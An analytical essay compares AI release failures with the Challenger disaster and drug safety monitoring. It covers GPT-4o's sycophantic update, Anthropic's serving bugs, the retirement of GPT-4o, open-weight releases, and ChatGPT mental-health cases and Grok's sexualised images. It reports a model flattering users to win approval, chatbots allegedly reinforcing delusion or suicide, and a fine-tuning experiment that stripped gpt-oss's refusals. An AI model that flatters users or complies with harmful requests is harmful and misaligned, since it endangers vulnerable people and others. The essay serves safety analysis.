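The A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one, is a form of staged rollout. Because it used real people, it should have been the strongest check. But it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better ones. A model that learned to win approval through flattery would do well in both training and the test. The Shuttle's backup software had a similar weakness, because it could share a mistake with the primary program. The test also favoured first impressions. In its earlier explanation, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term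 feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

None of these checks measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. The April version broke a written rule, so the lack of a detailed specification was not the obstacle here. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but had not made that research part of the launch process. Anthropic, a rival company, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

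A test for flattery might not have settled whether to release the update. *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, an essay by someone who led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, agrees that the company should have had such a test but questions what it would have shown. Most models flatter people to some degree, so managers would still have needed to decide how much was too much before seeing that users loved the new version.

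Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also notes that on 15 April OpenAI removed "mass manipulation" from the risks it assesses before a release under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe harms. That category might never have covered a chatbot's flattery, so the timing does not show that the removal let the update through. But the removal left the company with one fewer formal reason to examine how a model influences its users.

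### The testers who thought it felt off

Only expert testing, which OpenAI's staff call a "vibe check", produced a warning. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of some testers' subjective impressions. It launched the update, and a week later called that decision "the wrong call".

The two accounts of the warning differ. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep a conversation going and to validate the user. Three employees told them the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests. They spoke from memory and in some cases anonymously, but OpenAI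 had a reason to describe the warning as vague.

When Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch Challenger in the cold, NASA challenged the advice and Thiokol's managers overruled them. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the Rogers Commission that they had been left to prove the launch was unsafe, when others should have had to prove it was safe. OpenAI's testers were in much the same position. They knew the product well and were uneasy, but managers let the update go ahead because their unease was not proof. Brundage had complained about this burden of proof in March.

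The comparison is weaker when we look at what each group knew. Thiokol's engineers could name the part that might fail and explain why cold made failure more likely, and they had damaged rings from earlier flights. OpenAI's testers had only an impression of the model's personality. NASA had never plotted the O-ring data that would have supported the engineers, while OpenAI had collected its data, which supported a launch. An OpenAI manager who insisted on following the evidence would have released the update. The mistake was to treat a measure of approval as a measure of quality, and more data of the same kind would only have made the managers more confident.

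The stakes also differed. Thiokol and NASA knew that a failed joint could kill the crew, and nobody could shut down a solid-fuel booster once it was burning. OpenAI expected a "fairly subtle update" and could withdraw it, which makes its decision to launch easier to defend. But OpenAI could also have spent a few weeks on the testers' concern and lost little beyond some of the extra use the update brought, because no commitment like the shuttle's satellite launches depended on the release date.

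That extra use mattered to OpenAI. By April, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure there, and four employees said that HH did well on it. The pressure was milder than that of NASA's launch schedule, but it also gave managers a reason to prefer one answer. It had not gone away by October 2025, when the head of ChatGPT told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

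There are also signs of normalization of deviance. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before the April launch. If the A/B test compared HH with the version then in use, GG, the baseline was already sycophantic. HH would then have looked only somewhat warmer than normal, even though the norm had shifted. NASA had gradually come to accept more O-ring erosion in the same way.

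OpenAI's response was stricter than NASA's handling of the early erosion. It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B results look good, to add sycophancy tests, to let some volunteers try versions early, and to publish each update's known limitations. It also wrote that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. NASA had used the Shuttle's operational status to justify fewer reports, while OpenAI promised more. But OpenAI still decides for itself whether it has kept these promises.

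### Three faults that took weeks to find

OpenAI could react in two days because the fault was easy to see. Users posted examples of it all weekend. A few months later, Anthropic needed several weeks to find and fix three faults that made its model, Claude, give worse answers.

All of them arose in the software and servers that run the model for customers, not in training. Users began reporting worse answers in early August 2025, but the reports looked like the complaints any popular product attracts, and Anthropic did not open an investigation until late that month. The table follows Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are versions of Claude.

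| Fault | Began | Known extent | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | 0.8 percent of requests to Sonnet 4 at first, 16 percent in the worst hour on 31 August | First fix on 4 September, all platforms by 18 September |
| Foreign characters or obvious code errors appeared in answers | 25 August | Some requests to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | Rollback on 2 September |
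| The software sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rollback on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

The first fault sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long texts. At first it affected fewer than one request in a hundred. If users normally disliked 5 percent of answers and disliked every misrouted one, the total would have risen only to about 5.8 percent, which is easy to mistake for normal variation. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load between servers made the problem much worse. Complaints jumped, but engineers did not immediately connect them to the change.

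The fault also affected users unevenly, which the average did not show. Once a request had gone to a wrong server, the same user's later messages were likely to go there too. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted, and some had many. On Amazon's service the share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18 percent, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004 percent. Customers could therefore describe their own experience accurately and still disagree about whether Claude had become worse.

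The third fault was a bug that one patch hid and a later patch exposed. To write each word, Claude calculates how likely every possible next word is, then picks at random from the likely ones. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the most likely word was sometimes missing from the options, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they took to be the cause, a mismatch in numerical precision between parts of the calculation, and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely words quickly. Without the workaround, the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results.

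With this bug, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the result could depend on which operations had run just before or on whether debugging tools were switched on. Engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but rolled the change back there as a precaution. On 12 September Anthropic added Opus 3 to the affected models in its public notice, *Model output quality* (2025), and ten minutes later announced that it had found the root causes.

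Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers try the model by hand, and released changes to a small group of users first. The benchmarks missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it could still reach the right answer after a bad word. Anthropic's privacy rules also limit when engineers may read conversations, particularly ones that users have not sent in as feedback, so engineers often could not look at the answer that had gone wrong, whereas NASA could recover a spent booster from the sea and measure the erosion on its O-rings to a thousandth of an inch.

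Rollback worked well for Anthropic once it knew which change to reverse, but most of the delay came before then. Millions of users produce evidence quickly, as the case for iterative deployment assumes, but a developer still has to pick the fault out of everything else that users report. Anthropic promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the live service. It also asked users to keep reporting bad answers, because earlier reports had helped it isolate the faults.

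Complaints are a weaker safeguard against flattery, because many of the people being flattered are pleased. In March 2025, a month before the HH update, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, and it did not see how common disturbing conversations were. When it withdrew HH at the end of April, it returned those users to GG.

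## GPT-4o's retirement and open-weight models, releases that are hard to take back

OpenAI could withdraw its April 2025 update to GPT-4o within days partly because nobody had used it for long. The model itself had been in ChatGPT for 15 months when OpenAI tried to remove it that August, and enough people objected that the company put it back. A developer that publishes a model's weights has a harder problem, because it cannot switch off other people's copies.

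### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT without warning and gave users no way to switch back. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes the complaints that followed. Some people had built their work around a particular model and found that their methods no longer worked. They also suspected that ChatGPT, which now chose a model for each question without showing which, was giving them cheaper and weaker ones. Others missed GPT-4o's personality. One wrote, in a Reddit post that got 10,000 upvotes, that the model had helped them through "some of the darkest periods of my life".

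That Sunday, Altman said GPT-4o would return and admitted that "suddenly deprecating old models that users depended on in their workflows was a mistake" ("deprecating" is the industry's word for phasing out). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reports that OpenAI restored the model only for paying subscribers and planned to watch how many of them used it before deciding when to retire it.

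A warning would have helped people who needed time to adjust their work, but it might not have helped those who were attached to the model. Anthropic gave two months' notice before it shut off three Claude 3 models that summer, and about 200 people still held a funeral for them in a San Francisco warehouse.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, and that its newer models offered the warmth and help with creative work that people had missed. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that 0.1 percent was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by August 2025, so if OpenAI meant 0.1 percent of those, the number was closer to 700,000. The percentage is also a poor measure of how many people would have chosen GPT-4o if they could,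 because free users no longer had the option.

During a podcast interview with Altman, a host said thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the live chat. Some users tried to recreate GPT-4o by using OpenAI's service for developers to train a substitute on its answers. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that people who rely on a chatbot for support may grieve when they lose it, much as they would for a friend.

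These users partly missed the flattery that OpenAI had been trying to remove. The newer models also had guardrails that discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. By then OpenAI also faced lawsuits over conversations with GPT-4o. A company can expect its customers to agree when it withdraws a product that breaks down, but users who like an overly agreeable model will defend it.

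Businesses and developers kept access longer. Developers use the models through an API, which lets their own software send requests to OpenAI's servers. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI would remove one chat version from the API in February 2026 and keep others. The later dates come from OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* and its schedule for developers.

| Who used GPT-4o | When access ended |
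|---|---|
| Free users of ChatGPT | August 2025 |
| Paying subscribers | 13 February 2026, after a break of a few days in August 2025 |
| Developers using the version named chatgpt-4o-latest | 16 February 2026 |
| Business, enterprise and education customers, in custom chatbots | 3 April 2026 |
| Developers using the main versions | 14 January 2027 (planned) |

OpenAI will therefore have taken 17 months to withdraw GPT-4o, whereas the April episode lasted five days. Some access may remain even then, because OpenAI offers certain developers dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, though it gave three months for GPT-4o. It also reserves the right to retire a model sooner for safety or compliance reasons.

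OpenAI never lost the ability to switch GPT-4o off. Satellite owners and government agencies relied on the Shuttle much as users relied on GPT-4o, and NASA still grounded it after Challenger. Dependence is a bigger obstacle to withdrawing a product before a disaster, when the evidence of harm is still disputed and customers are certain to be angry.

### WizardLM-2, deleted within hours

In April 2024 a team at Microsoft Research Asia published WizardLM-2, a language model made by further training an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Within hours Microsoft deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models. In a 16 April statement reproduced by Android Authority, the team said it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing. The team had not released a model for some months and did not know the new procedure.

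Microsoft's rules required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024). The board tests, for instance, whether a model will produce violent or disturbing material. Microsoft had put the check in the right place, before release, but its researchers mistakenly published a model without that approval.

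Several people had downloaded the model before Microsoft deleted it, and they uploaded it again to the same two sites. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concludes that nobody can now remove it from the internet. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, had also put WizardLM-2 on its servers just before the withdrawal. It kept offering the model under another name, so people could use it without finding a copy themselves.

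None of these reports mentions any harm from the copies. WizardLM-2 was built on a Mistral model that was already public, so deleting it could not have removed much danger. But Microsoft still failed to withdraw its model, even though it reacted far faster than OpenAI did to GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, because other people already had copies. OpenAI held the only copies of its model.

### Why OpenAI delayed gpt-oss

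OpenAI faced the same problem in 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight model since GPT-2, and postponed the release twice. Altman attributed the first delay, in June, to something "unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'* (2025). On 11 July, with the release due the following week, he announced another delay for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". Gizmodo quotes him as saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Aidan Clark, who led the research, said "This one can't be deprecated" (The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025)).

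OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes on 5 August, about three weeks late, as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*. The smaller model is about 14 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a USB stick, and runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI warns in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that attackers could retrain the models to ignore their safety rules, and that it could not then add protections or revoke access.

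### Training the model to do harm

Developers of earlier open-weight models usually estimated the danger by reporting how often the model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) object that this tests only the released version, which an attacker can change. Before OpenAI released the larger gpt-oss model, the researchers retrained it to see how dangerous it could become.

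They imagined an attacker with skilled engineers, specialist data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests, which cut its refusals to almost zero without reducing its general scientific ability. They then trained one version in biology, with specialist questions and a web browser, and another in cybersecurity, with 264 hacking puzzles. They held back the hardest puzzles for the final test, which also included five simulated computer networks for the model to break into.

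The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its Preparedness Framework calls for stronger safeguards. In biology, a model is High if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues also compared the biology results with those of three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

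| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the harmful training | Large gains on several tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | Slight gains, within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one of the four main tests, worse on the other three; about equal on tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity group | Worse on every test |
| Compared with open-weight models | Clearly ahead on one main test, slightly ahead or level on the others | No comparison |
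| Remaining weakness | Worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures | Broke into none of the simulated networks without hints |

In cybersecurity, the model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. More training on hacking did little to correct these problems.

A refusal rate is a poor guide for open weights, as one biology result shows. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on a set of questions about biological threats because it refused them all. After retraining, it scored higher than human experts. OpenAI had also tried a protection that an attacker could not simply train away. It filtered hazardous material out of the model's initial training data and roughly halved some of the biology data. The halving seems to have achieved little, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a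 closed model of similar general ability that had learned from the full amount.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of dangerous biological capability but would not greatly advance what open models could already do. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and found that even the retrained model did not reach High, and the company went ahead with the release.

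Some of the study's limits make gpt-oss look more dangerous, relative to rival models, than it was. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rivals, so the rivals' true worst cases were probably worse than their scores. Other limits make gpt-oss look less dangerous. The training data was fairly small, the tools were simple, and a real attacker might do better with a more elaborate setup. The weights of gpt-oss will also stay the same while people keep finding better ways to train and use them, so a test in 2025 could not set a permanent upper limit on the harm the model could do.

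Wallace and colleagues also warn that if every developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than those already public, a series of small increases could add up to severe danger without any single release seeming to matter. NASA came to accept O-ring erosion in much the same way. Wallace and colleagues therefore want developers to measure absolute danger as well, which requires a fixed threshold.

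### A threshold outsiders could not see

OpenAI had a threshold but did not publish how it decides whether a model has crossed it. This was the main criticism from METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR reviewed the plan for the experiment before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine of them, while METR counts eight and considers its request for clear criteria only partly met.

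OpenAI first answered that request by saying it reaches its decisions through "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, the company said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not disclose or explain them. The formal shuttle reviews left records, so investigators could trace how NASA and Thiokol had raised the amount of O-ring damage they accepted. Outsiders have no such records to check whether OpenAI's standard has changed.

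The missing criteria mattered because o3 was a less reassuring point of comparison than its official rating suggests. It had already beaten the expert standard on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and fell short only on the test of finding errors in laboratory procedures. An early version of that test overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and ran all the models again. A model that scores a little below o3 may therefore be only a little below High.

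METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the published study and an earlier draft, though METR says its conclusions stayed the same. Like the outside panel that Congress created for NASA, METR could only advise. Its advice still improved the experiment, and the published disagreement helps readers judge how much to trust the result.

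### How far open models lag in late 2026

Much stronger open-weight models have appeared since gpt-oss. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in 2026 and later those of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Mistral published the trillion weights of Large 4. The company says the model leads all open-weight models on two programming benchmarks, according to a Russian news report, *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026).

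Open-weight models are still behind the best closed ones, but only by months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its index of general capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on how long a task each kind of model can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch's. The gap is longer in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in October 2026. The strongest open model in that field was then GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The British government's AI institute had found a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

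All these estimates predate the new closed flagship models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released within ten days in November 2026 (TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026)). The gap may have widened again, at least until the next open release.

The gpt-oss result looks dated if open models trail closed ones by only a few months. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology. If the lag is four to seven months, the best open models probably matched ChatGPT Agent's general ability by early 2026. Whether they also matched its skill in biology is only an inference, but a developer that repeated OpenAI's experiment on one of the strongest open models of late 2026 might well get a less reassuring result.

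Mistral says that Large 4 refuses 96.6 percent of harmful requests on three standard tests, more than any other open-weight model. The result is useful for businesses that want a well-behaved product, but Wallace and colleagues found this kind of measure inadequate for judging what an attacker could do. Mistral warns that the safeguards in its online service do not come with the downloaded weights, and that anyone who runs the model must build their own.

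### Testing before release, and the case for openness

An open-weight model, like a Shuttle booster, has to be tested mainly before launch. If a developer first offers the model only on its own servers, it can learn from how people use and misuse it while it can still change or withdraw it. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* describes how Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and published the weights afterwards. Once the weights are public, a developer can release a better version but cannot make anyone delete the old one. In this respect an open release leaves the developer with less control than NASA had after a launch, since NASA could ground its remaining orbiters after an accident.

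Supporters of open models reply that publishing the weights helps find faults. Outsiders need the developer's permission to examine a closed model in depth, and METR's review of gpt-oss shows how narrow that permission can be. Anyone can examine open weights and publish what they find. OctoAI, for example, ran the toxicity test on WizardLM-2 that Microsoft's researchers had missed, and published the results.

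Openness can also help defenders. The ability to find weaknesses in software is as useful for repairing them as for exploiting them, and Mistral promotes Large 4 partly for this purpose. Mozilla cites benefits beyond security, such as farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on their phones without a mobile signal. Open weights would also have solved the problem for GPT-4o's admirers, because OpenAI could not have taken away copies they held themselves.

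This reply is most convincing when people can make a model less dangerous without changing its weights. If researchers discover that an open model can break into a widely used program, for example, programmers can fix the program. Wallace and colleagues call for more investment in society's defences against biological and other threats for a similar reason. But if closed models show a dangerous ability first, defenders have perhaps four to seven months before an open model can match it. That may be enough time to fix a lot of vulnerable software, but it is probably too short to prepare for a new biological threat.

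## ChatGPT conversations and Grok images, small harms multiplied by many users

By October 2025 OpenAI had begun searching ChatGPT conversations for signs of distress. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.07 percent of users show possible signs of psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality, or of mania, a state of extreme energy and often grandiose ideas. It also estimates that 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit signs that they may be planning or intending suicide, and that the same share may be unusually attached to ChatGPT.

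Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* reports that Altman had recently put the number of weekly ChatGPT users at 800 million. At that scale, 560,000 people a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million show explicit signs of suicidal planning, according to The Daily Aus' *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress each week*. The 135 Shuttle missions carried fewer than a thousand people in total, even counting astronauts once for each flight.

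### People in distress and people harmed

OpenAI counted people in distress, whatever the cause. The 1.2 million includes people who were already suicidal and told ChatGPT so, even if the chatbot answered well and they then called a helpline. People whom ChatGPT had talked into a delusion would be among the 560,000, but the total doesn't separate them from the others. OpenAI points out that mental distress exists in every society, so any group of 800 million people will include a great deal of it. It gave no comparison with people who don't use ChatGPT, so its estimates cannot show whether users are worse off.

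One person can show several kinds of distress, so adding the categories together would count some people more than once. But the figures are weekly, and if different people appear in them each week, the number over a year is much larger.

OpenAI also warns that its system flags some harmless conversations, because a system strict enough to avoid false alarms would miss too many real emergencies. The company compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If the test caught every case and wrongly flagged one healthy person in 1,000, it would flag about 11 people in every 10,000, and ten of them would be healthy. Messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania are about as rare, at 0.01 percent of the total. Many of the 560,000 may therefore have been well, although the system must also have missed people who were not. OpenAI published its estimates without the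 error rates readers would need to correct for either mistake.

Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, had already advised some caution about such figures. Raicu quotes his warning that AI companies prefer to publish findings that make them look "on top of mental health impacts". OpenAI did publish the estimates alongside good news, an update to GPT-5 that it said handled such conversations much better.

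### How much the answers improved

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and family doctors helped OpenAI with the update. Some wrote ideal answers to difficult messages, and others rated answers from different models.

| | Psychosis and mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated fall in poor answers in real use, compared with the August version of GPT-5 | 65 percent | 65 percent | About 80 percent |
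| Fall in poor answers as judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39 percent | 52 percent | 42 percent |
| Good answers in automated tests, August version and new version | 27 and 92 percent | 77 and 91 percent | 50 and 97 percent |

The automated tests showed the largest improvement, with poor answers in conversations about psychosis and mania falling from 73 percent to 8 percent, a drop of almost nine-tenths. The clinicians found a smaller improvement, with about six poor answers from the new version for every ten from GPT-4o. The two results need not match, because the automated tests compared the new version with a different model.

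Both sets of tests used difficult conversations, so they do not show how often ChatGPT answers badly in ordinary use. OpenAI built the new tests for psychosis, mania and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models had handled less than ideally, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. Such tests are useful for finding remaining problems, but they favor a new model, since almost any different model will score better on questions selected because the old one got them wrong. The clinicians agreed about whether an answer was acceptable in only 71 to 77 percent of cases.

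All three measures are about ChatGPT's answers. Better answers should help, but OpenAI did not report what happened to the people who received them. It did change its release process, adding emotional reliance and emergencies such as psychosis to the standard safety tests for future models.

### The lawsuits and the question of cause

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI later that year. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI put a rushed release ahead of the safety of vulnerable users. Investigators said something similar about NASA's schedule. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes OpenAI's denial, which attributed any harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". In October 2025, six months after Adam died, OpenAI published an estimate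 that more than a million people had conversations about suicide with ChatGPT every week, so it would be difficult to call such conversations unforeseeable after that date.

By February 2026, OpenAI faced eight lawsuits over GPT-4o's overly affirming answers, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms*. In June, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several of the families, announced three more suits. Two of those plaintiffs say months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026).

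Other suits concern people killed by ChatGPT users. One is about a Connecticut man who killed his mother and then himself, and another is about a victim of a mass shooting at Florida State University. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT worsened the Connecticut man's mental crisis and failed to recognise the Florida gunman as a threat. If they are right, conversations with the chatbot contributed to physical harm, including to people who weren't using it.

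One of the October suits concerns a death that came after OpenAI's improvements. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) gives the family's account. Mathias had used ChatGPT for almost three years, mostly for homework and hobbies. In January 2026 he began asking it about Stoic philosophy. His parents allege that over the next three months it led him towards nihilism and reinforced troubling ideas about life and death. They say he asked it directly about ending his life on 30 March, that OpenAI alerted nobody, and that he died 23 days later. The family says police found no history of mental illness and identified the conversations as a contributing factor.

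These are allegations, and the families' lawyers chose which conversations to quote. Someone with the complete chat logs could check what ChatGPT wrote, but not what would have happened without it. People may use a chatbot more as they become more unwell, so heavy use can be a symptom of a crisis as well as a cause. A suicide that nobody could have prevented can also follow a conversation in which the chatbot responded well.

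To separate cause from coincidence, researchers would need to follow similar people who used different chatbots, or none, and record what happened to them offline. They could not ethically give vulnerable people a chatbot they expected to do harm, but they could compare versions a developer already planned to release. The journalist Kashmir Hill asked in June 2025 how widespread these breaks with reality were. OpenAI's figures show roughly how many users may be having one in a given week, but not how many of those users ChatGPT made worse.

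### A harm to one user in 100,000

Trials before release often miss rare harms. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a new version of a chatbot causes a mental health crisis in one user in 100,000 who would otherwise have been fine, and the developer first tries it on 50,000 people. The expected number of cases is 0.5, so the developer has about a 61 percent chance of seeing none. After a full release to 800 million people, the same version would harm about 8,000. The developer would need a trial of about 300,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case before release.

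A case in the trial might also go unrecognised. Suppose 20 in every 100,000 users would have had a crisis over the same period anyway. A trial of 50,000 people would then include an average of 10 crises with the old version and 10.5 with the new one, too small a difference to detect. Among 800 million users, the new version would raise the number from 160,000 to 168,000. That increase would be far too large to be luck, because chance rarely moves a total of that size by more than a thousand. But the developer could recognise the increase only if it knew the normal number to within 5 percent.

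A staged rollout could supply that normal number if the developer assigned people to the groups at random. Suppose 40 million people get the new version and 40 million keep the old one. The developer should expect about 8,400 crises in the first group and 8,000 in the second. The difference is about three times the typical variation due to chance, which is a good reason to stop the rollout. By then the new version would have harmed about 400 people, rather than the 8,000 it would have harmed if everyone had received it.

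Detecting these harms depends on somebody counting crises, which OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update did not do. A developer with hundreds of millions of users can measure almost any effect, but only if it thinks to look for it. Otherwise the effect stays hidden in the averages. Some outcomes also go unrecorded. When a user stops writing, the developer cannot tell from the chat log whether they recovered, lost interest or died.

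### Side effects of medicines

Drug regulators have long dealt with this problem. A company usually tests a new drug on a few thousand people before approval, far too few to reveal a side effect that occurs in one patient in 100,000. After approval, doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected reactions to a regulator, whose staff look for reactions that are reported unusually often with a particular drug. A single report proves little, but a cluster can prompt a controlled study. The regulator can then add a warning, restrict who may take the drug or remove it from sale.

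Side-effect reports are better at revealing strange side effects than common illnesses, because a doctor has no reason to blame a drug for one more heart attack. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial showed that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Depression and suicidal thoughts are common too, so developers and regulators should not expect complaints alone to reveal how much harm a chatbot does.

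Drug regulation is a better model for chatbots than test flights are. The central question about a death linked to a drug or a chatbot is whether the person would have died anyway, which nobody had to ask about the crew when a Shuttle broke apart. Drugs and chatbots may also help many of the people who use them, and some of the 1.2 million may be safer because ChatGPT sent them to a helpline. Withdrawing a useful drug also does harm, which is why regulators have restrictions and warnings as alternatives.

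Drug monitoring is an imperfect model for AI products. Developers change a chatbot every few months, unlike a drug, so a case reported in the autumn may involve a version that no longer exists. Patients usually get powerful drugs from a doctor who knows their history, but a ChatGPT user may not be known to anyone who could judge the risk. Drug regulators can demand reports of serious harm, whereas OpenAI chose for itself what to count and publish in October 2025. The images people made with Grok also harmed others, while a drug's side effects fall mostly on the person who takes it.

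### Millions of images in nine days

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which built it into his social network, X. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and has since renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence. In December 2025, Grok gained a feature that let people on X alter a photograph by sending a short instruction to the chatbot's public account, which then posted the result publicly. Users began asking it to undress people, mostly women and sometimes children. This could happen to people who had never used Grok or even heard of it.

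On 31 December Musk posted a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to detect women and one to detect sexual content, and checked some of the results by hand. They estimated that at least 41 percent of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

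The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that Musk has sued over earlier research, randomly sampled 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It classified 12,995 as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applied to about 4.6 million images, that share gives three million. The group's number is higher partly because it included men and children and counted swimwear and underwear as sexual.

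The group's estimate that about 23,000 images showed children is based on 101 pictures in the sample. Sampling error could put the true number between roughly 19,000 and 28,000, and the difficulty of judging age from a picture adds more uncertainty. Other evidence leaves little doubt that such images existed. Digital Trends' *Child abuse material continues to surface on X despite Elon Musk’s promises* (2026) reports that a Canadian child protection centre identified 65 cases, some involving children whom the authorities already knew as victims of abuse.

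Neither total is a count of victims. The group did not look at the original photographs or the instructions, or determine who had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some people may have asked for pictures of themselves, and others may appear in hundreds of images. Even so, the scale was new. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest websites for fake sexual videos of real people, held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.

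Outsiders could measure this harm quickly because it was public. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) appeared on 5 January, less than a week after Musk's post, with an analysis of more than 20,000 images and 50,000 requests. Just over half of the images showed people in minimal clothing. Nobody outside OpenAI could do the same with ChatGPT's private conversations.

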